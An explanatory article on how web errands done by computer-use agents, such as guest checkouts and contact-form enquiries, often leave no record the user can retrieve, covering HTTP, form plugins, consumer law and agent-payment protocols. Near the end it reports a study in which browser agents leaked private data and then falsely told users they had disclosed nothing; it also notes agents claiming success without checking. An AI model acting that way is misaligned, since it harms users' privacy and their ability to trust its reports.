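# Web actions by computer-use agents that leave no record the user can retrieve

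## Where the record of a web action is kept, and when the user cannot reach it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or desktop by reading the screen or page, clicking, and typing. People give such agents web errands such as ordering a spare part or asking a roofer for a quote. When an errand goes through the user's account on a site, the site keeps an order history or sent folder that the user can open later. Many errands do not involve an account, because shops often let customers check out as guests and contact forms seldom require a login. The user may then have little evidence that the errand was completed except the agent's own statement.

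A user-accessible record is evidence of an action that the user can fetch later without the agent's help or a special favour from the site. An action can leave traces without leaving such a record. If an agent sends a message through a roofer's web form, for example, the roofer probably has the message, and the company that runs the agent may have a screenshot of the completed form. But the user cannot open the roofer's inbox, and the screenshot comes from the same system whose work the user wants to check.

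Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, an agent that can run programs, browse and change files on its owner's behalf. Participants often doubted that they could tell what the agent had changed, and one worried that "afterward I may have no idea what else it changed". They wanted a way to audit the agent afterward, as well as warnings beforehand. The interviewers had shown them mock-ups of audit screens, which probably made them express more interest in auditing. Most of the worries concerned files and settings on the participants' own computers, which they can at least inspect, whereas a submitted web form is stored on someone else's machine.

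### The agent loop

A language model cannot click on anything by itself, so a surrounding program, usually called a harness, does the clicking. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes a five-step cycle: the harness sends the model a task, reads the actions the model returns (such as clicking or typing), carries them out in order, sends back a new screenshot, and repeats until the model returns no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls this cycle the "agent loop".

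The model's only information about what happened on the site is what the harness sends back, which can be limited. In Anthropic's design, the harness must return an image when the model requests a screenshot, but after a click it may return only the text "OK". This confirms that the click took place on the virtual screen, not how the website responded. The model can also request several actions at once, and if the batch does not end with a screenshot, it may not see the effect of the last click. Anthropic warns developers that its model Claude sometimes proceeds as if its actions had succeeded without checking, and suggests prompting it to take and assess a screenshot after each step.

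The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another action or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds. A closing message such as "I've sent your request" is therefore the model's interpretation of the last screens it received, and it can be wrong even when every screenshot is genuine.

OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask for the user's approval immediately before it submits a form, posts something, changes a subscription or pays. If the developer does this, the user's approval stays in the conversation. It is decent evidence of what the user authorised just before the action, but it doesn't show what the site received.

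### From the click to the confirmation page

Suppose the agent fills in the roofer's form with a name, an email address and a description of the leak, and clicks "Submit". Code on the page usually checks the fields first. If they pass, the browser builds the final request, the one HTTP request that commits the action.

Browsers and web servers exchange messages through a protocol called HTTP. Its core standard, RFC 9110 (RFC Editor, June 2022), defines a method called POST, which sends the server a payload to process by its own rules. Here, the payload is the contents of the form fields. It is sent in the body of the request, not in the web address. A browser history lists addresses, so it can show that somebody visited the roofer's contact page but not what the agent wrote there.

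The user cannot see what the server does next with the message. The server may write it to a database, email it to the office, pass it to an outside customer-service system, or drop it. HTTP lets the site decide this, and also whether to log each request.

The server then sends a response, which opens with a three-digit status code. Codes that begin with 2 mean success. With a 200, the response to a POST contains a page describing the status or result of the action. With a 303, the server directs the browser to a different page, which the browser fetches with a second request. Either way, the browser shows a confirmation page ("Thank you, we received your message"), the harness takes a screenshot of it, and the model reports success to the user.

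If a 303 redirect leads to a thank-you page with a fixed address and fixed wording, anyone can open that page without having submitted anything. A screenshot of it taken after a click on "Submit" is still fair evidence that the form went through, because sites normally send a browser there only after a successful submission. But the screenshot doesn't show what was submitted. A confirmation page with a reference number or a copy of the message is much stronger evidence, since the roofer's staff can look the number up.

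When a POST request creates a new item on the server, the HTTP standard published by the RFC Editor recommends a 201 response with an address for that item. If a contact form worked this way, and the site let the sender open the address later, the sender would have a record they could retrieve without an account. A site that only forwards the message to an office inbox has no such item to link to.

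### Sent, received, accepted, acted on

Saying that a web action "worked" can mean four things. The action is *sent* when the final request leaves the browser, and *received* when that request reaches the recipient's server. It is *accepted* when the site's software takes the request as valid and keeps it for processing, and *acted on* when the recipient does what the request asked for.

An agent can successfully click a form's submit button without the browser sending anything. For example, if the phone number is in the wrong format, the page may block the submission and show a small red error message above the visible part of the screen.

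When a connection drops, the browser often cannot tell whether the request never arrived or the response was lost. Under the HTTP standard published by the RFC Editor, software should therefore not repeat a POST automatically unless it can establish that a repeat is harmless or that the original never took effect. Some programs retry anyway, based on a guess that it is safe. An agent that clicks "Place order" again after an error page is also guessing, and the user may end up with two orders. OpenAI described a related fault in the launch version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page for a feature in which ChatGPT operates a browser on a remote computer. The final screenshot could be blank even though the task had completed. OpenAI told users to review the linked source or result before retrying, but after a contact form is submitted there is often no result to review.

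A site can receive a request without accepting it. A spam filter may discard the roofer enquiry and still return the thank-you page, so that spammers can't tell they were blocked. Even an accepted request may never be carried out. The enquiry may go to an inbox the office no longer reads, or the shop may take the order and cancel it the next morning because the part is out of stock.

A success code means that the server received, understood and accepted the request. It is fairly good evidence that the request was received, though many sites put a gateway in front of their own servers, and the request may get no further than the gateway. It is weaker evidence that the request was accepted, because the site's programmers choose which code to return, and some sites send a 200 with a page that asks the visitor to correct an error. It provides very little evidence that the server acted on the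 request. The HTTP standard describes one success code, 202, as "intentionally noncommittal". A server that returns it has taken in the request for later processing, may never act on it, and has no way in HTTP to send a second status code once the outcome is known.

An agent that works from screenshots sees the page but not the HTTP status code that came with it. The status code and the payload are saved if something in the browser captures the network traffic, which taking screenshots does not do.

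The distinction between delivering a message and acting on it is much older than the web. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) use the example of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. These acknowledgements were never very helpful to applications, which needed to know whether the computer at the far end had acted on the message. Only the application at that end could report "I did it" or "I didn't". A thank-you page is more useful than an ARPANET acknowledgement because it does come from the application. But that application is the form software, so the page doesn't show whether the roofer has acted on the message.

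A request can also pass through every stage with the wrong data in it. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at MIT that checked data on each hop between gateway computers, but not while a gateway copied it internally. One gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes during this copying, about once in every million bytes. The fault corrupted an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings. An agent that mistypes the user's email address in a roofer's contact form causes the same problem on a small scale, since each step reports success and the roofer's reply goes to a stranger. For file transfers, the paper's remedy is to read the stored copy back and compare it with the original. A user can do this with an order page or a published comment, but not with most contact forms.

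### Four places where a record may lie

The agent-side trace is whatever the agent, its browser or its provider stored about the run, such as screenshots, step logs and network traffic. The user can usually read part of it in the conversation. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* explains that screenshots of the tabs Claude works in become part of the conversation, and on several paid plans Anthropic saves those sessions in the user's history. Other people may be able to read the trace too. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that sharing a chat also gives anyone with the link screenshots of what Gemini did in its remote browser.

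How long the record lasts and how complete it is depend on the product. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn, OpenAI kept screenshots until the user deleted the chat, then removed them within 90 days. A limited number of authorised staff and contractors could view them for purposes such as abuse investigations and support. The system took no screenshots while the user had control of the browser. OpenAI's compliance logs included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, so an employer who used them to find out what an agent had submitted would have seen only the request and the reply.

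Browser history helps only if the agent used the user's browser. Venkat's *Chrome’s AI history search splits your activity from Gemini "Auto Browse"* reports that Chrome's history search now separates pages the user opened from pages Gemini visited. According to a later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's servers and keeps its own data, so its activity does not appear in the history on the user's laptop.

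The best ordinary evidence of a web action is in the user's own accounts, such as a confirmation email or a charge on a card statement, because it reaches the user without passing through the agent. The user can read it, as can the email provider or the bank. But this evidence depends on what the agent entered. If the agent typed the wrong email address, the confirmation exists but the user never sees it.

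The recipient-side record is whatever the receiving site stored, such as a database entry, a server log line or an email in the office inbox. It is often the fullest record of what the agent submitted. The recipient's staff and suppliers can read it, but the user has to ask for it, either informally or through an access request, which is a legal demand that an organisation disclose the personal data it holds about the person asking. A site could also volunteer a signed receipt, which is a statement that the action took place, accompanied by a cryptographic signature that others can check.

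Anyone can read a comment or wiki edit on a public page for as long as the site keeps it up. The site can hold it for moderation or delete it, and the user cannot tell from a missing comment which earlier stage failed.

### What an account adds

HTTP is stateless, meaning a server can interpret each request on its own. Under the HTTP standard, a server must not assume that two requests on the same connection come from the same program, unless the connection is secured and specific to that program. Any information that ties a request to a person therefore has to be sent with the request. After a login, this is usually a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request to the site.

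An account lets the site record actions under a stable identity, and it usually gives the user a history page that lists these records. The page may omit some of them (an enquiry sent while logged in often does not appear there), and the site can change it, but the user can open it without asking anyone.

An unauthenticated request is one that a site processes without identifying which account, if any, it comes from. The site may still store the user's name in its database, but the user has no page that displays the record. The network address in the server's log is not much help either when the agent works from a remote browser, because the connection comes from the provider's computer. Cookies can help for a while if a shop shows a guest's latest order to the browser that placed it. With a cloud browser, those cookies are stored on the remote machine and are deleted when the user clears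 that browser's data.

At launch, ChatGPT's cloud browser could not sign in or pay, so it submitted everything without a login. One use OpenAI suggested was requesting quotes from businesses through public forms. OpenAI has since added sign-in and still gives requesting quotes as an example.

### Five kinds of action

| Kind of action | Example | What the user can usually fetch later |
|---|---|---|
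| Guest purchase | Ordering a spare part without an account | A confirmation email and a card or bank entry |
| Contact form | Asking a roofer for a quote | Often nothing; sometimes an automatic copy by email |
| Comment or wiki edit without an account | Correcting a date in an article | The public page, if the site publishes the text and keeps it |
| Sign-up, unsubscribe or other request without a login | Leaving a mailing list | Sometimes an email; otherwise only later effects, such as mail that stops |
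| Message through a chat window, a marketplace or another person's account | Asking a shop's support chat about a delivery | Sometimes a transcript or a message thread, if the user can open the account that holds it |

Web actions vary in how much of a record they leave the user. A guest order normally leaves an email from the shop and a charge from the bank, and either is enough to start a dispute. A contact form may leave the user nothing, not even a copy of the message. The text then exists only in the recipient's systems and perhaps in a screenshot taken just before the agent submitted the form.

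## Buying as a guest: an order with no account behind it

A guest purchase leaves more evidence than a contact form because the shop has to take payment and deliver something. Guest purchases are also common for agents. Sadanani wrote in *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, a March 2026 post from the payment company Stripe, that "most agentic commerce still behaves like a guest checkout", since the shop learns who the customer is only at purchase. Stripe sells a digital wallet meant to ease this problem, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem. But Sadanani was writing about shops that had built special connections for agents, and an agent that fills in a shop's ordinary web page looks even more like any other guest.

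### From the cart to the doorstep

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a drain pump for a dishwasher. The agent puts the pump in the cart, picks "Check out as guest", types an email address, a delivery address and card details, and clicks "Place order", which sends the final request. The shop's payment processor asks the bank that issued the card to approve the amount. If the bank approves, the shop creates an order with a number, shows a confirmation page and sends an email.

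TechRadar's *I'm a payments expert*, a column by the managing director of the consultancy PSE Consulting, describes early shopping agents buying as guests. The shop receives the card details as if a person had typed them and probably doesn't know an agent is involved. If the wrong item arrives, the user has to take it up with a shop whose website they never visited. Its staff will probably ask for the order number and the email address used, and the user may know neither.

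The confirmation page lasts the shortest time because it exists in the browser that placed the order. If that was a cloud browser and the session has closed, the user usually can't reload the page and has only whatever screenshots the agent's provider kept. The user still has the order number if the agent copied it correctly into its reply, but must rely on the agent's report until they try the number on the shop's site.

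The confirmation email is better evidence, and it normally lists the items, the price and the delivery address. If the agent mistypes the user's email address, the user won't receive the confirmation and may also miss shipping notices and download links, which go to the same address. A relay address forwards mail to the user's inbox while hiding their real address from the shop. The confirmation still arrives, but if the user later gives the shop their usual address, the shop will find no order under it.

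The card entry doesn't depend on the email address. A pending charge often appears in the banking app within minutes, with a company name and an amount. It shows that the bank approved a payment, but not that an order exists, because a shop can get approval and then fail to create the order. In that case, the pending charge usually disappears after a few days. The entry doesn't list what the agent bought, and it may name a parent company the user has never heard of.

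In the EU, banks generally have to get the cardholder's approval for an online card payment, with exemptions for small amounts, for instance. This is an obstacle for shopping agents, as TechRadar's columnist says, but the user also learns of the payment from the approval request as it happens.

Some orders do not appear on the user's usual bank or card statement. Charges to a virtual card, a separate card number often limited to one purchase or one shop, may appear only in the issuer's app. With a pay-later order, the lender pays the shop and the user's first instalment may not be due for weeks, so the early evidence is in the lender's app and emails. A free sample or an order paid for entirely with a voucher produces no charge, so if the email address was also mistyped, the user has almost no record of the order until the parcel arrives.

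Many shops have an order-lookup page where a guest enters the order number and an email address or postcode to see the order's current status. Where one exists, it is probably the best record of a guest order that the user can get, because it shows what is in the shop's own database at the time the user looks. The user's details must match what the agent typed at checkout. If the agent wrote "gmial.com", the user has to enter "gmial.com" too, and the easiest way to discover the typo is from a screenshot of the completed checkout form.

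Delivery of the pump shows that the shop acted on the order, but it comes late and depends on the address the agent typed. It is also the only trace that a fraudulent shop can't easily fake. The TechRadar column warns of sites built to trick agents into fake checkouts. Such a site can show a confirmation page, send an email and charge the card without ever shipping the pump.

### When the connection drops after "Place order"

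Suppose the agent clicks "Place order", the page hangs for a minute, and the browser shows a network error. As with any dropped connection, the agent can't tell whether the order exists, and taking another screenshot of the error won't help.

Without an account, the user has no order history to check, and the lookup page requires an order number that would have appeared on the confirmation page, which never loaded. If the agent clicks again, it may place a duplicate order. If it gives up, the user may end up with no pump, or with two if they buy one elsewhere while the first is in the post.

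Programmers have a standard way to make retries safe when software sends requests directly to other software. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Placing an order normally isn't idempotent, but a program can make it so with a unique identifier called an idempotency key. The program generates the key before its first attempt and sends it with the request, and the server stores it with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the server returns the first result instead of creating a new order. The program can therefore retry without creating a duplicate order for as long as the server keeps the key, and it generates a new key only for a new purchase.

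An agent working through a web page usually can't attach the key, because the program that sends the request has to do that, and here that program is the browser, running the shop's code. The agent only clicks the button. Even if the agent could alter the browser's network traffic, a key would have no effect unless the shop's server checked for it.

Some shops protect against duplicate orders. The page may disable the button after one click or include a hidden token that the server accepts only once. The agent normally can't tell from a screenshot whether there is a token. These protections rarely prevent a duplicate if the agent reloads the shop, fills the cart again and checks out, because that looks the same as a customer ordering another pump.

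Before retrying, the agent can first check the cart in the same browser. Many shops empty the cart when they create the order, so an empty cart suggests that the order went through. A full cart suggests that it didn't, though some shops clear the cart only when the confirmation page loads. After that, the agent or the user has to look for a confirmation email and a pending charge.

### What an hour without an email shows

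The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that the shop created the order in 60% of dropped connections, and that the user sees a confirmation email within an hour for 95% of created orders. Suppose also that shops never send confirmations for orders they didn't create. Out of 100 dropped connections, 60 have an order, and the user sees an email for 57 of those. That leaves 43 cases with no email, 3 with an order and 40 without. So an hour without an email lowers the chance that an order exists from 60% to 3 in 43, or about 7%.

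In general, let *p* be the chance that an order exists before anyone checks, and *e* the chance that an existing order produces a visible email by the time of the check. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(order exists, given no email) = *p*(1 − *e*) / [*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)]

With the figures above, that is 0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4) = 0.03 / 0.43 ≈ 0.07.

If every retry succeeds, an agent that always retries at once will buy a second pump in 60 of the 100 cases. An agent that waits an hour and retries only if no email has come will do so in 3. An hour's delay matters little when buying a dishwasher part, but concert tickets may sell out in that time.

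The result depends heavily on *e*, which must be the chance that the user sees an email, not just that the shop sends one. Suppose typos and spam filters reduce it to 70%. After an hour's silence, there is still a 31% chance that an order exists, and retrying looks too risky. The starting probability, *p*, matters too. If the agent saw a confirmation page with an order number, *p* might be 98%. With *e* at 95%, silence would lower that only to about 71%, and the user should suspect the email address before doubting the order.

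A second check helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose 90% of orders also produce a visible pending charge within an hour, and missing charges are unrelated to missing emails. If neither appears within the hour, the 7% falls to below 1%. Waiting for a shipping notice as well would help less, because it goes to the same email address as the confirmation.

### What the law makes the shop send

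Article 8(7) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive (2011) requires a trader who sells to a consumer at a distance to confirm the contract on a durable medium within a reasonable time, and at the latest when the goods arrive. A durable medium lets consumers store information addressed personally to them, keep it for as long as they need it, and reproduce it unchanged. Paper and email both count, but a confirmation page on the shop's website probably doesn't, because the shop can change or remove it. In *Content Services* (2012), decided under an earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a link to information on the trader's site was not enough.

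The confirmation must include the main terms, such as what the goods are, the total price and who the trader is, unless the trader has already supplied them on a durable medium. It gives the user much better evidence than a card statement does. But the deadline is loose enough that a shop can comply by putting a printed confirmation in the parcel, so the 95% in the example above would have to reflect what shops usually do rather than what the directive requires.

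The E-Commerce Directive (2000) requires a faster response from online sellers, who under Article 11 must acknowledge a consumer's order "without undue delay and by electronic means". The acknowledgement only confirms that the order was received, and under many shops' terms the contract begins later, for example when the goods ship. The article doesn't require a form that the customer can keep, so a confirmation page in the agent's browser might be enough. It also requires shops to let consumers find and correct input errors before ordering. Shops commonly do this with a review page, which is the agent's last good chance to catch a mistyped email address.

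Since 19 June 2026, an EU rule has required online shops to offer an online withdrawal function for contracts that consumers have a right to cancel. After a consumer uses it, the shop must send an acknowledgement on a durable medium with the date and time. For most goods, the withdrawal period ends 14 days after delivery. A user who ends up with two pumps can therefore cancel one order and get a dated record of the cancellation.

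No general federal rule in the United States requires a shop to confirm an online order. The closest rule, the Federal Trade Commission's Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule, covers shipping. A seller must have a reasonable basis to expect that it can ship within the time it advertised, or within 30 days if it advertised none. If it can't, it must notify the buyer and offer the chance to cancel for a refund. The first message the rule requires may therefore be a delay notice. For subscriptions that renew automatically, California also requires the seller to send an acknowledgement that the customer can keep.

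US credit-card law partly fills this gap. Under Regulation Z, which implements the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder can dispute a charge in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. The grounds include goods that never arrived and a request for documentary evidence of the charge. A guest who lost or never received the confirmation email can use a dispute to get details of the purchase through the card issuer.

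### Authorisation and acceptance in agent-payment protocols

Shops built these records for human customers. Since 2025, payment and AI companies have published protocols that let an agent order through an API (an interface for structured requests between programs) instead of a web page. These protocols can supply evidence that the user authorised the purchase, evidence that the shop accepted it, or both. A bank needs proof of authorisation to decide whether a charge was unauthorised, but a user whose pump never came needs proof that the shop took the order.

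The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) mostly improves the evidence of acceptance. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes it as an open standard created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. The agent's platform opens a checkout session on the shop's server, updates it as the cart changes, and then completes it. The protocol's reference page, *Checkout*, says a completed order must have an identifier and a permanent web address where the customer can view the details. This is close to what the HTTP standard recommends for newly created items. If the address opens without a login and the agent passes it on, the user has a record even if the email address was mistyped. A receipt link and a flag showing whether the shop sent a confirmation email are optional.

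After a dropped connection, ACP also lets the agent ask the shop's server for the state of the session, where "completed" means that the order exists. If the agent tries to complete the same session again, the server should return a conflict error. Idempotency keys are optional in the ACP reference, but under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, ChatGPT sends one with every call, and shops notify ChatGPT when they create or update an order. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, requires a key whenever an agent completes a checkout through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a rival standard led by Google.

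An API can still confirm an order that the shop later rejects. Sadanani raised the case of a shop's older back-end system rejecting an order after a fraud check, when the agent has already confirmed it. Stripe's *Sell through agents as a SaaS platform*, a guide for companies that run shops on behalf of others, describes a partial remedy in which Stripe asks the seller's platform to approve or decline the order before confirming success to the agent. This helps only if the seller runs its checks at that point.

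AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, is mainly about authorisation. It centres on the mandate, a signed digital statement of what the user has allowed. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop first signs the cart's contents and price. The user then sees the final cart on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model, and approves it. The mandate for this approval contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the shop's signed cart, so nobody can later attach the approval to a different cart.

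AP2 also lets an agent buy things while the user is away. The user approves limits in advance, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The shop and the payment companies can then check the purchase against the limits. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100.

The shop has to answer a checkout mandate with a separate receipt marked as a success or an error, and a success receipt can include an order reference. The mandate alone doesn't show whether the shop accepted it.

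| AP2 record | Who signs it | What it is evidence of | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | The user's side | The user authorised this purchase | The shop |
| Payment Mandate | The user's side | The user authorised payment for it | The payment companies |
| Checkout Receipt | The shop | The shop accepted or rejected the order | The shopping agent |
| Payment Receipt | The payment processor | The processor accepted or rejected the payment | The shopping agent and the provider of the payment credential; sometimes the card network |

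"The user's side" in the table is vague because AP2 allows the signature to come from either the user's own key or the key of a trusted agent provider, which signs after the user has approved on the provider's screen. When the provider signs, the proof of authorisation depends on the provider's honesty and security. That is a weakness for a user who says they never approved the purchase.

The receipts go to the agent, and AP2 doesn't require anyone to pass them on to the user. The specification also leaves out how long each party must keep the records and how anyone retrieves them later, though it notes that an automated way to fetch the checkout mandate would be very useful. A shop-signed receipt is strong evidence of acceptance, but if it exists only in the agent provider's logs, it is not yet a user-accessible record. (Signed receipts for actions other than payments raise further problems,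 which a later section covers.)

Under AP2, when the user is away, an agent that has presented one advance mandate must not present another until it receives a receipt showing a rejection. This prevents double purchases but causes some missed ones. If the receipt goes missing, the agent has to find out what happened before it tries another shop.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, also concerns authorisation. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in, describes it as a way for banks, card networks and shops to check what the user approved. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Mastercard expects the record to help resolve disputes, but how much it would help is still unclear. When asked who would be responsible if an agent made an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard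 referred to Verifiable Intent without naming a responsible party.

### How far the protocols had got by late 2026

Few purchases by computer-use agents are likely to produce these records yet. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, so neither is a finished industry standard. *AP2*, a guide by the software vendor Lumar, described adoption as "early pilots" when Lumar last checked it on 28 July 2026.

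ACP has had more setbacks than UCP. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops, lists ACP as active but "pivoted to retailer app model". *Stripe Sessions 2026*, a post on the trade blog eCommerce Fastlane and not the strongest source, reports that OpenAI shut down Instant Checkout, its feature for buying inside ChatGPT, on 4 March 2026. Walmart had offered about 200,000 products there, and they sold at roughly a third of the rate they did when shoppers clicked through to Walmart's own site. According to Mastercard's guide, eligible US shops could already sell through UCP in Google's AI search and the Gemini app.

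Sataua reported that in September Mastercard had just launched a virtual card that people can give to an agent, with limits on how much it can spend and at which shops, while Visa was still deploying its own scheme. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reported efforts to connect the competing systems. A single standard looks unlikely to prevail, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advised shops in October not to wait for one.

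Many agents still fill in web forms. Mastercard's guide treats form filling as the starting point for shops, even though bot checks and changing page layouts cause problems for it. A virtual card limits what the agent can spend and gives the user a charge to look for. But it doesn't give the agent an idempotency key, and the shop still sends its confirmation to whatever email address the agent typed.

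## Contact forms: a message with no sent folder

An enquiry sent through a contact form involves no payment or parcel, so the user lacks the evidence that a guest order would leave. The business may not reply until the following week, if it replies at all.

A user might ask an agent to request an appointment at a physiotherapy clinic. The agent enters the user's name, email address and phone number, writes two sentences about a sore knee, and clicks "Send". The page displays "Thanks for contacting us! We will get in touch with you shortly." The agent reports that it has requested the appointment. A week later, the user has heard nothing. The clinic may be busy, or the request may never have reached anyone there.

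### From "Send" to the clinic's inbox

Many small organisations run their websites on WordPress and add a contact form with a plugin. The documentation for two widely used plugins, Contact Form 7 and Gravity Forms, shows several places where the clinic request could get lost.

The page's own checks run first. A false thank-you message is unusual at this stage, but it can appear if the developer made the page show it as soon as someone clicks, without waiting for the server.

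The server then repeats the checks, because a sender can bypass code that runs in the browser. If a request fails, the server normally returns another error message, but a badly built form can redirect visitors to the same thank-you page whether or not the checks passed.

A site may deliberately show a misleading thank-you message when its spam filter blocks a submission. One common filter is the honeypot, a form field that human visitors can't see. Simple spam programs fill in every field they find in the page's code, so the server treats any submission with text in the hidden field as spam. According to Gravity Forms' developer page *gform_abort_submission_with_confirmation*, when the plugin blocks such a submission, the server doesn't save the message or notify the staff, but still displays a confirmation. The confirmation is the same two sentences that the agent saw on the clinic's site.

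Those sentences are the default for new forms, so a clinic that never changed them shows them to everyone. If the clinic set up its own thank-you page, seeing the default text may mean the submission was flagged. A reply in a support thread started by the WordPress user drahcir1976 explained that Gravity Forms doesn't send flagged visitors to the site's own thank-you page, and that newer versions let the owner write a separate message for them. But an agent on its first visit doesn't know what message the clinic usually shows.

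These filters are meant to stop software from filling in forms, so they may also catch computer-use agents. Gravity Forms can also flag a submission if a value that the page's JavaScript should have inserted is missing, if the sender clicked too soon after the page loaded, or if a text field contains a link. An agent that works from screenshots will usually leave the hidden field alone because it can't see it, while one that reads the page's code might fill it in. Waiting too long, perhaps for the user's approval, can also cause trouble because the form contains a hidden value that expires. It is unclear how often agents fail these checks.

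People also fail these spam checks. According to Gravity Forms' *Troubleshooting Entries Marked as Spam*, a browser's autofill can put text in the hidden field, and an outdated copy of the page can lack the JavaScript value. Sites can also use reCAPTCHA, a Google service that scores how likely a visitor is to be human. If the owner sets the required score at 0.9 or higher, the filter will probably flag most or all submissions. On a WordPress forum, dsawyers reported that an add-on called Zero Spam had marked entries from a pet-boarding form as spam. The note on the entry didn't include a reason, and the business disabled the add-on to let emails through.

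Gravity Forms can either discard flagged messages or keep them in a spam list, according to Kirkwold's *How to Enable Anti-Spam Honeypot for WordPress Forms* (2024), which recommends keeping them for important forms. UNC School of Medicine's *Reducing Spam in Gravity Forms* gives the school's website owners the same advice. If the clinic follows this advice, the request still exists, but the plugin doesn't notify staff, so someone has to check the list to find it.

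When Contact Form 7 suspects spam, it displays "There was an error trying to send your message", the same message it displays when the email to staff fails. The Contact Form 7 FAQ explains that the message doesn't mention spam because a real spammer shouldn't learn about the filter and a genuine sender might be angry to be called a spammer. This is much better for the user than a false thank-you, because the agent can report a failure. The agent may also be able to tell which failure it was. Under the plugin's standard styling, described in Contact Form 7's *Form status* (2023), the message has an orange border for spam and a red one for a mail failure, and the page's code also distinguishes the two. A screenshot can therefore be more informative than the agent's summary of it.

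Once a message passes the spam filter, the site has to store it or forward it. Gravity Forms normally saves an entry in the site's database, so a copy remains if the notification email goes missing. Staff who work from their inbox may never see that copy, though. Contact Form 7 only sends an email unless the owner installs a separate plugin to save messages. If that email is lost, the clinic may have no copy of the request.

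A message submitted through a contact form can be lost even after the site displays "It has been sent". Contact Form 7 shows that text when WordPress's mail function, *wp_mail*, finishes without an error. According to the function's reference page, a successful result doesn't mean anyone received the email. By default, WordPress sends from an address beginning "wordpress@" at the site's own domain, and some hosting companies block mail from that address if it doesn't exist. The recipient's spam filter may also catch the email.

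Part of a message can get lost too. In Contact Form 7, the site owner designs the form and the email template separately. If the clinic added a phone number field to the form but not to the template, the email arrives without the number. The receptionist can't call the person who sent the request, even though the agent's screenshot shows the phone number correctly filled in.

### What silence shows

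The silence formula from the guest order works here too, again with invented numbers. Suppose that 90% of requests arrive, meaning that they reach an inbox or list that staff actually use. Suppose also that 30% of sites send an automatic reply when a request arrives, that the user sees every such reply, and that sites send none for requests that get lost. If no automatic reply comes, the chance that the request arrived is:

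0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.73 ≈ 86%

Silence lowers the chance only from 90% to about 86%, because most sites in this example never send an automatic reply. By comparison, 95% of existing guest orders produced a visible email. At that rate, silence would lower the chance from 90% to about 31%.

An agent can make a missing confirmation more informative by noting whether the page tells users to expect one. If the clinic's form includes the line "You will receive a confirmation by email", the chance that a successful submission produces an email is probably much closer to the shop's 95% than to 30%. The user would then have reason to start worrying if no email arrived within an hour or so.

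A week without a reply from a person is stronger evidence that the request never arrived than a missing automatic reply is. Suppose the clinic answers 80% of the requests that reach it within a week, whether or not it sends automatic replies. After a week with neither kind of reply, the chance that the request arrived falls to about 56%. The user can't tell whether the request got lost or the clinic ignored it, but it makes sense to try again.

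Trying again is less risky than with an order, since a duplicate enquiry usually takes the clinic a minute to handle and doesn't harm the user. But a phone call is better than resubmitting the same form. If a spam filter caught the first attempt, it will probably catch an identical second one, and the user will still have no appointment despite getting another thank-you message.

### What helps

The table compares six aids by the four levels: sent, received, accepted and acted on.

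| Aid | Level it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reply | Received, and usually accepted | Staff may not have seen the request |
| Ticket number | Accepted, if it comes from the system that staff use | Staff can close a ticket without doing anything |
| "Send me a copy" option | Received, along with the wording | The copy may reach the user when the clinic's own email fails |
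| Reply address the user controls | None by itself; a personal reply to it can show that staff acted on the request | A typo sends the reply to someone else |
| Saved copy of the text | None by itself; sent, if it comes from a record of the final request | A copy of a draft may differ from what the browser sent |
| Contact by a second channel | Accepted, if staff find the request; acted on, if they confirm that they have booked it | If they can't find it, the user still doesn't know where it got lost |

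How much an automatic reply proves depends on the form software. Contact Form 7 sends the reply only after successfully sending the main email, so the reply is good evidence that the request at least left the clinic's web server. Gravity Forms doesn't process notifications for messages it marks as spam, so an automatic reply set up as a notification suggests that the request got past the spam filter.

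A ticket number is usually better, but if it appears only on the confirmation page, the agent has to copy it, as with an order number. If a form offers a "Send me a copy" option, it is worth ticking because it gives the user something close to a sent folder.

The saved text matters most when something goes wrong. A user who calls the clinic needs to know which dates the agent proposed and which phone number it gave. The simplest method is for the agent to put the exact text into the conversation just before it submits the form. (Capturing the final request, which a later section covers, is more reliable.)

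An agent's summary can't replace a copy of the message, particularly if the user wants to know what the agent disclosed. *AgentTell* (2026) tested browser agents that had picked up private information on one website and then worked on another. The agents leaked it in 61.1% of sessions, despite instructions not to disclose it. In 34.5% of the leaking sessions, the agent falsely told the user in its final response that it had disclosed no personal or account information. The agents leaked information through their actions on the second site, so even a perfect copy of a form message might miss some leaks.

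### Other companies that may hold the data

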